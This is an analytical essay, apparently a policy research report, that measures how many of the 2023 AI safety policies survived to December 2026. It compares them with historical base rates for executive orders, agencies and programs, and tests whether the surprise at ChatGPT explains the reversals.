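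Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). On the same day, 29 September, Trump and the chief executives signed their accord. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, stood with them and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call (*Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

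Warner also tried to pass an AI safety bill in the Senate without a full vote, which works only if no senator objects, but a Republican objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

A single objection, rather than a vote, stopped Warner, and he can try again. But passing a contested bill in the ordinary way usually takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, then a majority in the House and the president's signature. Three and a half years after Altman's testimony, Congress had not required frontier models to be tested.

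### What California and New York took over

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

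SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. California enacted the law eight months after Trump revoked that order. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and many of these duties closely follow promises that companies had already made.

| Earlier promise | What SB 53 requires of large developers |
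|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Publish one, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days |
| Publish reports on new models | Publish a report no later than the model's release |
| Let independent experts help test models | Disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Describe the protections in the framework |
| Share information about risks with governments | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
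| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Nothing |

The deadline for reports prohibits a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which makes their voluntary promises enforceable without setting their content. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons, so in February 2026 Anthropic could still drop its promise to pause.

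New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its original version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the act much closer to California's law. The amended law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

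Both laws in effect replace some of the promises companies made in 2023, mainly those on publishing and reporting. Neither requires a developer to give a government access to a model before release, and each legislature had to drop its strictest provision to get its governor's signature.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 Republicans in the House added a clause to the budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI until 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*, the Senate's commerce committee then added penalties for states that disobeyed. But members of both parties opposed the clause, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's best-known allies in the House. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed.

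Trump then acted alone, ordering federal agencies in December 2025 to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit their access to certain federal funds, including money for broadband, as Mollenkamp explains in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. No court is known to have struck it down.

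The later proposals offer federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would set federal rules and override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft of September would also override state laws, but it would create a power to block models, which no state has. If Congress passed something like the Senate draft, the loss of SB 53 would count as revocation with a stronger functional successor. If it passed only the override, the duty to publish safety frameworks would end.

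### How much protection a law gives

| Measure | End of January 2025 | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act as a whole | Kept, mostly not yet due | Kept, changes proposed | Diluted |
| Its duties for general-purpose models | Kept, not yet due | Kept | Kept, with fines possible |
| Its high-risk rules | Kept, not yet due | Kept, delay proposed | Diluted |
| China's Interim Measures | Kept | Kept | Kept, no change known |
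| Canada's AI and Data Act | Left unimplemented | Left unimplemented | Left unimplemented |
| UK frontier AI bill | Promised, no bill | Left unimplemented | Left unimplemented |
| US Senate licensing proposals | Left unimplemented | Left unimplemented | Left unimplemented |
| California's SB 53 | Not yet passed | Functional successor, signed | Functional successor, in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet passed | Functional successor, signed | Functional successor, due in January 2027 |

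Trump cancelled Biden's order with one signature, while the Commission, Parliament and Council took almost eight months to change part of the AI Act. No legislature or court is known to have revoked any of the laws in the table. But the comparison overstates the advantage of legislation if it leaves out the bills that failed in Ottawa, London and Washington. A government that insists on a statute is more likely to get a lasting policy, but it also runs a greater risk of getting none.

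China's rules don't fit this explanation well. Regulators issued them and could have replaced them at any time, yet they have outlasted far more formal documents. The same people have been in charge in Beijing throughout, and they still want what the rules do.

The difficulty of passing a law in the United States kept Congress from licensing frontier models or making tests compulsory. It also kept Congress from overriding the states, which is why California's law still stands.

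## Counting the results and comparing them with ordinary policies

By early December 2026, Biden's executive order was the only one of the ten measures from 2023 to be formally cancelled. Of the other nine, six count as kept and three as diluted.

| Measure | Legal form | End of January 2025 | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | Agency rule | Kept | Kept | Kept |
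| White House commitments, July signatories | Voluntary commitment | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| White House commitments, September signatories | Voluntary commitment | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked |
| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary code | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Bletchley Declaration | Summit declaration | Kept | Diluted | Diluted |
| Bletchley statement on testing | Summit declaration, with companies | Kept | Kept | Kept |
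| US AI Safety Institute | Government body without its own statute | Kept | Diluted (renamed) | Diluted (renamed again) |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Government body without its own statute | Kept | Kept (renamed) | Kept (renamed) |
| EU AI Act | Statute | Kept | Kept | Diluted |
| Total kept | | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The Bletchley Declaration was hard to code because its pledges had different outcomes. It is coded by what happened to its language on severe risk, which was its main content. The count excludes the bills that failed in Ottawa, London and Washington because they were never adopted.

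Nine of the ten measures were still intact at the end of January 2025. The losses since then have all been partial, and more may follow, because three years is not long for a policy.

### Three ways to count survivors

| Measure | Same name? | Text or mandate still stands? | Does it still do its main job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | Yes | Yes | Yes, companies file chatbots before launch |
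| White House commitments, July | Yes | Yes | Unknown, no full check since 2024 |
| White House commitments, September | Yes | Yes | Unknown, no full check since 2024 |
| Executive Order 14110 | No | No | No, developers need not report large training runs |
| G7 code of conduct | Yes | Yes | Unknown, companies describe themselves |
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | No, governments no longer use its language on severe risk |
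| Bletchley statement on testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, governments test unreleased models |
| US AI Safety Institute | No | Yes, rewritten | Yes, it tests unreleased models |
| UK AI Safety Institute | No | Yes, narrowed | Yes, it tests unreleased models |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, amended | Unknown, developers of general-purpose models could not be fined until August 2026 |
| Total "yes" | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10, or 8 if every unknown is a yes |

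The share of 2023 policies that survived ranges from 40% to 90%, depending on what counts as survival. The lowest figure counts only policies proven to still serve their function, while the highest counts all those whose text remains. All of these figures are defensible, so the choice of measure can support an argument that the policies collapsed or that they held up.

Names are the worst of the three guides to whether a policy lasted. Two of the three measures that lost their names still involve testing models, while the Bletchley Declaration has kept its name but lost most of its use. Texts are a better guide, but they are little help in judging voluntary promises.

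The count by function also has a weakness, because three of its four clear survivors serve the same function, government testing of unreleased models. These three are the two institutes and the statement calling for governments to do this testing. The fourth is China's filing system.

### How little ten cases can prove

Suppose that the ten measures were a random draw from a large pool of similar policies. The share that survived would then be an estimate of the share in the whole pool, and a confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For small samples, statisticians often use a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

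(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share that survived, n is the number of measures, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When six of ten measures survive, the interval runs from 31% to 83%.

The result is similar if we add the safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for themselves in 2023, both of which now count as diluted. That makes six survivors out of twelve. The formula then gives (0.660 ± 0.325) / 1.320, an interval from 25% to 75%, so the result is consistent with three-quarters of these policies lasting or only one-quarter. We would need more than 90 measures to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points.

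Even these intervals are too narrow, because the measures are not independent. Two came from the same summit, several depended on the same governments, and a single American election affected at least three of them.

The choice of what to count matters about as much as chance does.

| Way of counting | Kept | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten measures, as coded above | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
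| Diluted measures count as survivors | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| AI Act judged only by its duties for general-purpose models | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| China's rules left out, White House commitments counted once | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22–78% |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies added | 6 of 12 | 50% | 25–75% |
| Biden's order split into ten main provisions | 10 of 19 | 53% | 32–73% |
| Biden's order split into 150 requirements, confirmed completions count as survivors | 55 of 159 | 35% | 28–42% |
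| Biden's order split into 150 requirements, all counted as lost | 6 of 159 | 4% | 2–8% |

A good argument for the third row is that the AI Act is on the list only because negotiators reshaped it in 2023, and the duties they added for general-purpose models are intact.

The last three rows all describe the same order. If it counts as one measure, 60% of the policies survived, but almost none did if it counts as 150 requirements that Trump cancelled together. The 35% figure is a minimum because it relies on the 49 requirements that Stanford HAI could confirm as finished by June 2024.

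The two rows with 159 items have the narrowest intervals in the table and are the least trustworthy. The formula counts each requirement as a separate test of whether policies last, but Trump revoked all 150 with one signature, so splitting the document into requirements adds no evidence about how presidents treat such documents.

### How long executive orders usually last

The count alone proves little, so it helps to know the *base rate*, which is how often comparable policies end. Executive orders are a good place to start because the US government numbers them and records what happened to each.

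*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) used survival analysis to study executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. Medical researchers use this method to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of the study. The data supported Thrower's theory that an order's lifespan depends partly on features fixed at signing and partly on the later political climate. Thrower's later article, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, reported that orders written during conflict between the branches of government last longer, and attributed this to their higher quality and broader consensus.

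Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2021. They counted about 1,600 revocations among roughly 6,500 orders, or one in four. They also corrected errors in the original data, which credited 65 revocations to the wrong president. The corrected results were broadly similar, but many were fragile. Adding or removing control variables could make most of the main effects positive, negative or too uncertain to call. The most robust predictor of revocation was disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one who inherited it.

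The one-in-four figure covers orders revoked by any later president, sometimes decades afterwards, so the next presidential term is a fairer comparison for Biden's order. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked about 11% of non-ceremonial orders in that time. Revocation was about 4.5 percentage points more likely if the next president came from the other party. It was also more likely for orders that mostly set rules or start a process than for those that move property, money or staff, which are harder to undo. Biden's AI order mostly told officials to write and plan things, and a Republican inherited it, so a reasonable guess would have been about a 15% chance of revocation.

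The one factor in the order's favor was that Biden signed it while Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. According to Thrower's finding, this should have made the order more durable, but that is one of the results that changed with the choice of control variables, so it deserves little weight.

The base rate also depends on what counts as an ending. *Between Two Fires*, an unsigned manuscript on the same subject, covers orders issued between 1949 and 2013. Presidents later revoked 31% of them, but they changed half in some way, including by amendment.

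A single order can also distort the figures. In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed one that revoked more than 360 others, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Without it, the share of orders ever revoked would fall from about 25% to about 19%. Reagan set a record for revocations but changed very little policy. The White House called the revoked orders "obsolete or inactive", and Lowande and Poznansky agree that most had outlived their purpose.

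### The orders Trump revoked on his first day

Trump's mass revocation of 20 January 2025 was different because many of the orders were still in use. It is also the most direct comparison for the AI order, since he cancelled that order and the others on the same day.

The law firm Crowell & Moring counted 78 revoked items in *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* (2025). In the Federal Register text, 67 of these are executive orders and 11 are memorandums. Biden's first order was number 13985 and the last one on the list is 14143, so he signed at least 159. Trump therefore revoked at most 42% of Biden's orders that day. He revoked more in the following months, so the final share is higher.

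Few of these orders had anything to do with AI. Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025) puts 11 items on the list under diversity, 11 under climate and the environment, and 10 under public health. Six of the orders only settled who would run a department or office if its leaders died or resigned. Many of the health orders dealt with Covid, itself a sudden shock, but most of the list was unrelated to any sudden event.

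Earlier presidents had been more selective. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. An order inherited by a president of the other party was therefore much more likely to be revoked in 2025 than the historical average suggests. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* counts 292 new orders that Trump signed between January 2025 and 22 October 2026, more than either Obama or Bush signed in two full terms. If the next president is as thorough as Trump was, many of those will be revoked too.

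Taking the list by date makes the AI order look less ordinary.

| When Biden signed the orders | Number signed | Revoked on 20 January 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January to 4 February 2021 | 29 | 24 | 83% |
| 2023 | About 25 | 5 | About 20% |
| Whole presidency | At least 159 | 67 | At most 42% |

Trump revoked most of the orders Biden signed in his first two weeks, when a new president typically reverses his predecessor and announces his priorities. He left most of Biden's 2023 orders in place. The five he revoked from that year concerned racial equity, the review of regulations, environmental justice, Covid vaccination and AI. The AI order therefore fared worse than most orders of its age, but five cases are too few to show whether Trump revoked it because of its subject, its author's politics or something else.

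These figures count cancelled documents and don't measure how much of the work under them stopped. Crowell & Moring point out that agencies have sometimes taken years to rewrite their rules after a new order. An audit of the other 66 orders would probably find that many of them, like the AI order, left finished reports and surviving programs.

### How long agencies and programs usually last

The two safety institutes need a different comparison, with other government agencies. Political scientists used to believe that agencies are almost never abolished, partly because Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only 27 of 421 had been terminated. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, argued that Kaufman's sample was biased toward survivors because it left out agencies created after 1923 and abolished before 1973.

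Lewis instead followed 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the government's official manual, which lists abolished agencies as well as existing ones. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Kaufman's figure was 6%, which shows how strongly a base rate can depend on which agencies are in the sample.

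Lewis used a statistical model to estimate what raises or lowers the risk that an agency will end in a given year, if it has lasted until then:

- Having been created by statute roughly halves the risk.
- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raises it by about 67%.
- Control of the White House and Congress by the same party roughly doubles it.
- War raises it to about two and a half times the peacetime level.

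The American institute had no statute, and from January 2025 the other party controlled both the presidency and Congress. The data contain 6,550 agency-years, so an average agency had a risk of about 3.8% a year (251 ÷ 6,550). Multiplying this by 1.67 and by 2 gives nearly 13%. At that rate, the institute was likely to last from Trump's inauguration to December 2026, with a chance of about three in four.

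Lewis counted an agency that kept some of its work as terminated only if its name, location and functions had all changed. A new name alone was not enough, nor was a transfer of the whole agency to another department. The American institute has a new name and some new functions but is still part of NIST, so it would not count as terminated. It might not have been in the sample at all, since Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small for the manual.

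British ministers behave similarly. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied the survival of UK executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, and found that ministers tend to close agencies that earlier ministers created, especially those that get a lot of media attention. An agency's performance against its targets made no difference. A Conservative government founded the British institute, a Labour one inherited it, and it has had plenty of publicity. It is part of a ministry rather than an executive agency, but judging by these findings, it has done rather well to survive.

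For laws, the nearest comparison is a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who followed American federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 to see how long each lasted and how its risk of ending changed with the makeup of Congress. As the Niskanen Center summarizes their results, a program has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially during its first decade, and about a 1% chance of ending outright. Around 15% end within 20 years. Programs that last a decade are much more likely to continue unchanged.

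The Niskanen Center also mentions *Congress in Reverse*, a book by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, which found that a law's risk of repeal rises at first. The AI Act has been law only since 2024, so its risk of repeal may not have peaked yet.

### Did the measures of 2023 do worse than their own kind?

These studies provide a basis for comparison for four of the ten measures: the executive order, the two institutes and the AI Act. The other six are Chinese agency rules, summit declarations and company promises, which none of the studies covers.

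We can estimate only roughly how many of the four should have survived, because the estimate applies American rates to a British institute and a European law.

| Measure | Ordinary chance of surviving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 85% | Orders in the next presidential term |
| US institute | 76% | Agencies under an unfriendly president and a united government, two years |
| UK institute | 89% | Average agency, three years |
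| EU AI Act | 97% | Federal programs, three years |

If the four measures survived or ended independently of each other, the chance that all four survived would be 0.85 × 0.76 × 0.89 × 0.97 ≈ 56%, and the chance of losing at least one would be 44%. The chance of a loss rises to 62% if we replace the order's 85% survival rate with 58%, the rate for Biden's orders on 20 January 2025. One of the four did end, so the measures of 2023 were not cancelled at an unusual rate.

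Under the audit's rules, three of the four had ended or been diluted by December 2026. A federal program has about a 13% chance of ending or changing substantially within three years. If that rate applied to each of the four, the chance of three or more ending or changing substantially would be below 1%.

That comparison is probably unfair to the AI measures. The American institute counts as diluted because of a line-by-line reading of its task list and publications, and the AI Act because legislators postponed and narrowed part of it. Nobody can read hundreds of federal programs so closely. Someone who examined ordinary agencies that closely would probably find many that had quietly lost duties, budgets or directors.

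The executive order did worse than most others, whether we compare it with the historical record, with all of Biden's orders or with those he signed in 2023. But it is a single case, and an outcome with a 15% or 20% chance is not rare. We have no good evidence that the 2023 measures as a group were cancelled more often than ordinary policies of the same legal form. We don't yet know whether they were weakened more often, because no one has audited ordinary policies by the same rules.

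## Testing whether surprise caused the reversals

As a group, the measures of 2023 did not end unusually often, but surprise could still be the reason why particular ones did. On this view, ChatGPT alarmed officials, who adopted whatever they could adopt fastest, and the policies fell once the alarm had passed. The argument has five steps:

1. A surprise makes officials willing to act, but only for a short time.
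2. Because they are in a hurry, they choose instruments that are quick to adopt.
3. Instruments that are quick to adopt are also quick to undo.
4. The public's attention moves on.
5. Policies that began in surprise therefore tend to end early.

Most of the research behind these steps concerns financial crises, the environment and the organization of government. Some of it supports the argument and some is evidence against it.

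### How long does a window stay open?

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window, a short period when a problem, a solution and the political mood align. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution, so one usually has to be ready beforehand.

This supports the idea that officials have little time, but they don't necessarily adopt hasty policies as a result. Much of what they used in 2023 was older than ChatGPT. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Biden based his reporting requirement on a law from 1950.

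Some policy windows may never close. Zahariadis's *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams* uses American national security policy to examine whether policy can change while a window stays open. AI could be similar, since developers release new models every few months and any of them might alarm officials again.

Thomas Birkland's work examines how *focusing events*, which are sudden, rare and harmful, open policy windows. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, these events can reveal present and possible future harms and mobilize people to address the policy failures behind them. ChatGPT's release was sudden and rare, but it did little immediate harm. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still treats it as a focusing event, and also as a "carefully staged" media event. The second description is hard to reconcile with how little attention OpenAI expected.

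ChatGPT left mostly worried experts rather than victims, which may have affected how long the policies lasted. People harmed by a bank failure or a plane crash have a personal reason to keep pressing for reform.

### Does haste produce weak policy?

The law professor Roberta Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that, in a financial crisis, legislators who want to be re-elected have to act before anyone knows what went wrong. She says they turn to proposals that advocates have had ready for years, often for a different problem. One of her examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of corporate accounting scandals. She finds that its rules on audit committees and auditors had little research behind them.

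But Romano's examples are statutes, including the 66-page Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 848-page Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Fear can therefore lead to much more than declarations and executive orders. Congress passed no such law on AI in 2023, possibly because voters had already lost money and jobs in financial crises, while the worst dangers of AI were still predictions.

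One person can usually cancel a policy that one person could adopt, but that doesn't explain why anyone would want to cancel it. China's interim measures, for example, have lasted although regulators could easily replace them.

Romano worries that crisis laws last too long. Congress took decades to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking. It took 11 years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law against foreign bribery, and eight to exempt the smallest companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's auditing rules. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she describes an "Iron Law" in which Congress acts in a crisis with little information and adopts ready-made solutions that fit badly, and the checks and balances of American government then make those solutions very hard to remove.

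Not everyone accepts her account of where such laws come from. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) reviews it as one of several theories. In a later statistical study, Romano (2024) found that crises and financial legislation are correlated, and that crisis laws differ from others in their regulatory impact. These findings don't show that crisis laws are more easily reversed.

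So surprise can lead a president to make policy that is too easy to remove, or a legislature to make policy that is too hard to remove.

### Does attention fade?

In 1972 Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle*. At first, few people care about a problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it, until people realize how much they would have to give up to solve it. Interest gradually declines, and the problem ends up in a "post-problem" stage.

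Downs based this on his impressions of environmental policy. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on 2,071 changes to US federal organizations between 1933 and 1982, taken from the government's official manual. The paper sorted the changes into new bodies, replacements of existing bodies, and closures without a replacement.

The study did find cycles, with at least one clear peak decade in almost every policy area. But in the five areas compared, governments were on average 66% more active after a peak than before it. Much of the later activity involved replacing existing bodies. In commerce, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. In agriculture, 114 of the 172 changes over the whole period were replacements, and at most nine were outright closures.

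By this standard, the US safety institute is an ordinary case. It has been renamed twice and given a new list of tasks, as usually happens to government bodies after attention peaks.

It is also doubtful that attention to AI has faded. Diplomats stopped writing about catastrophe, but the American public was still worried in September 2026.

### Erosion, and what resists it

John Coffee, another law professor, explains why a policy would suffer when attention does fade. Banks are few, rich and better organized than investors, who are scattered. A crisis allows an ambitious politician to rally the investors, but afterwards the banks regain their influence. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, calls the result the "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which reform is followed by half-hearted implementation, weak enforcement and finally erosion by the legislature. Coffee (2018) wrote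 that since 2012 American financial regulation had moved almost entirely toward deregulation. Officials had even rolled back the stress tests for banks, which he thought might be the most useful part of Dodd-Frank.

Coffee and Romano write about the same two statutes, and they contradict each other less than it seems, because Romano looks mainly at what remains in the law and Coffee at what officials do with it. A statute can remain law for decades while regulators make little use of it. Dodd-Frank called for 400 final rules, and Romano notes that agencies had already missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary.

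Romano and Coffee disagree about whether crisis laws deserve to last. Romano thinks these laws are mostly mistakes. Coffee accepts that they contain flaws, but thinks the later part of the cycle usually removes the flaws quickly and then removes much of the protection too.

The EU's high-risk rules fit Coffee's curve best of the AI policies in the audit. Companies lobbied against them, the technical standards came late, and lawmakers then postponed and narrowed the rules. But the rules predated the surprise. Biden's order fits the curve badly, because agencies were still making good progress on it when a new president cancelled it in a day.

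In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to major reforms after they pass, including tax reform, airline deregulation and emissions trading. He argues that the ones that last break up the old arrangement between officials and interest groups and change the politics of the subject. After Congress deregulated the airlines, for instance, it abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and the airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, points out that Patashnik chose the most difficult kind of reform, one that serves the general public and has no powerful group behind it.

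AI safety policy is mostly of that kind. If Patashnik is right, the mood in which officials adopted a policy matters less than whether anyone came to depend on it. Academics depended on the research computing pilot, and developers got useful test results from the US institute. Hardly anyone outside government depended on the duty to report large training runs.

### Comparing measures from the same window

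Four things other than surprise could also explain the reversals: a change of party, a weak legal form, pressure from industry, and rivalry with China. Biden's order is the worst case for telling these explanations apart, because all of them would lead us to expect its reversal. The other party took over, and the new president could cancel the order with a signature. Companies were resisting its reporting requirement, and Trump regarded the order as an obstacle to American dominance in AI.

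The US safety institute is a more useful case, because Trump kept it. Surprise, party and a weak legal form applied to the institute as much as to the order, so they can't explain why he kept one and revoked the other. But the order required companies to report to the government, while the institute tested models only with the companies' agreement.

Britain's government also changed hands, and its safety institute had no statute of its own either. But a change of party endangers a policy only if the new party opposes it, and the institute survived because Labour wanted even more oversight of advanced AI than the Conservatives did.

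### Two rules on chip exports

The US rules on exporting AI chips are a good test because the two main ones were issued outside the surprise window. The Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, and extended these controls several times up to December 2024.

The AI Diffusion Rule came out on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. According to the law firm Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), it would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. It sorted countries into three tiers, with the easiest access for close allies and the strictest limits for countries such as China. It also covered the weights of some closed AI models. On 13 May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that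 it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

The older controls stayed in force, though Trump loosened them in December 2025 when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.

Surprise can't explain why the Diffusion Rule ended. Freifeld described it in Reuters in March 2026 as the culmination of a four-year effort to limit China's access to advanced chips. Yet Commerce dropped it after four months, while Biden's AI order lasted almost fifteen months. Biden's officials did issue the rule in a hurry, but they did so because they were about to lose office.

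Party and legal form don't explain the different outcomes either, because the same department issued both rules under the same president, and the same successor inherited them. One difference is that companies had already lived with the 2022 controls for more than two years, while the Diffusion Rule had never applied to anyone. Another is that the 2022 controls were aimed mainly at China, while the Diffusion Rule also limited what American companies could sell to friendly countries.

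On the day Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule, it also issued three documents that tightened controls on China. In one, it warned that using certain Huawei chips could break American export law. This only partly fits the idea that rivalry with China decides which policies last, because both administrations wanted to stay ahead of China but differed on how to do it. Biden's officials thought a worldwide licensing system was the way.

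Commerce promised a simpler replacement. Under a draft from February 2026, foreign countries might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees before they could buy 200,000 chips or more. People who had seen the draft told Reuters it looked burdensome too, and Commerce withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official thought the administration was divided over how to combine AI dominance with national security. Trump's officials had cancelled the rule with one announcement, but ten months later they had not agreed on a replacement.

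### What prompted the American turn of 2026

In spring 2026 Trump's White House began planning for the government to examine new models before release, an idea it had rejected a year earlier. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's abilities.

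Officials wanted to avoid the political fallout from a devastating cyberattack, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), which relies on reporting by the New York Times. They were also interested in what such models could do for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

Several other things had changed by then:

- David Sacks, the adviser who had championed deregulation, left his post in March. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and treasury secretary Scott Bessent then took a more active part in AI policy.
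- The public was increasingly anxious about AI's effect on jobs, energy costs, education and mental health, and both parties in Congress were concerned.
- Hundreds of states, cities and counties had passed moratoriums on data centers, The Information reported.
- Other countries had begun to write their own AI rules, which The Week's *AI* lists as a cause along with Mythos and Sacks's departure.

These causes overlap too much to measure separately, but the events of May give some idea of their strength. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said that risky models should be released only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). A week later, disagreements among officials and preparations for Trump's summit with China were holding up the plan, according to Axios' *AI executive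 action stalled by infighting* (2026).

On 21 May, the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly raised an industry worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

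He signed a weaker version of the order 12 days later. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the May draft as giving the government a 90-day window before release, while the signed order allows up to 30 days. So Sacks, an industry-friendly adviser, could still delay the policy after leaving his post. But the White House did not abandon it, which suggests that Mythos was a stronger influence than Sacks.

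The industry's position also changed. People at leading AI companies told Axios in early May that they were cooperating to avoid harsher measures. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the government intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI in June, executives told Politico that this improvised approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. The industry had donated heavily to Trump so that he would leave it alone, but now it was asking him for formal rules. Whether the industry pushes for or against regulation therefore depends on what companies expect to face without it.

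### Does the turn count against partisanship?

Pre-release testing returned under the same president, so Republican opposition to it was not inevitable. Some of Trump's allies wanted to go further than he did. Days before he cancelled the May signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others on the populist right urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

Partisanship still seems to have affected the policies that came back. Trump's framework is voluntary, whereas Biden's reporting duty was mandatory. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them when he announced the accord in September. Trump also rejected a slowdown that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had supported. Garekar (2026), in *Why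 Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, gives competition with China as a central reason.

The turn is good evidence that surprise leads governments to adopt policies. Officials were drafting an order within weeks of an alarming model's appearance. They also had solutions available, as Kingdon would expect. The plan followed Britain's approach, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026), and the renamed American institute was already testing models, so two institutions from the first surprise helped shape the response to the second.

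But it is not yet evidence that surprise leads to reversal. If the fragility argument is right, Trump's own order is in danger, because it too came quickly and the next president can cancel it. The order also started badly. According to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), orderly oversight lasted two weeks before the government intervened against Anthropic. Late that month, according to Axios, Sacks publicly warned that the country was abandoning its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

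The surprise at Mythos may last longer than the surprise at ChatGPT. ChatGPT made an existing ability visible, while Mythos had an ability that worried people who defend computer networks for a living, and they will have less reason to relax as later models improve.

The turn also suggests that a reversal can be temporary. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon's remark that people who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". Supporters of federal oversight waited about sixteen months between the revocation of Biden's order and the signing of Trump's.

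### What would have predicted each outcome

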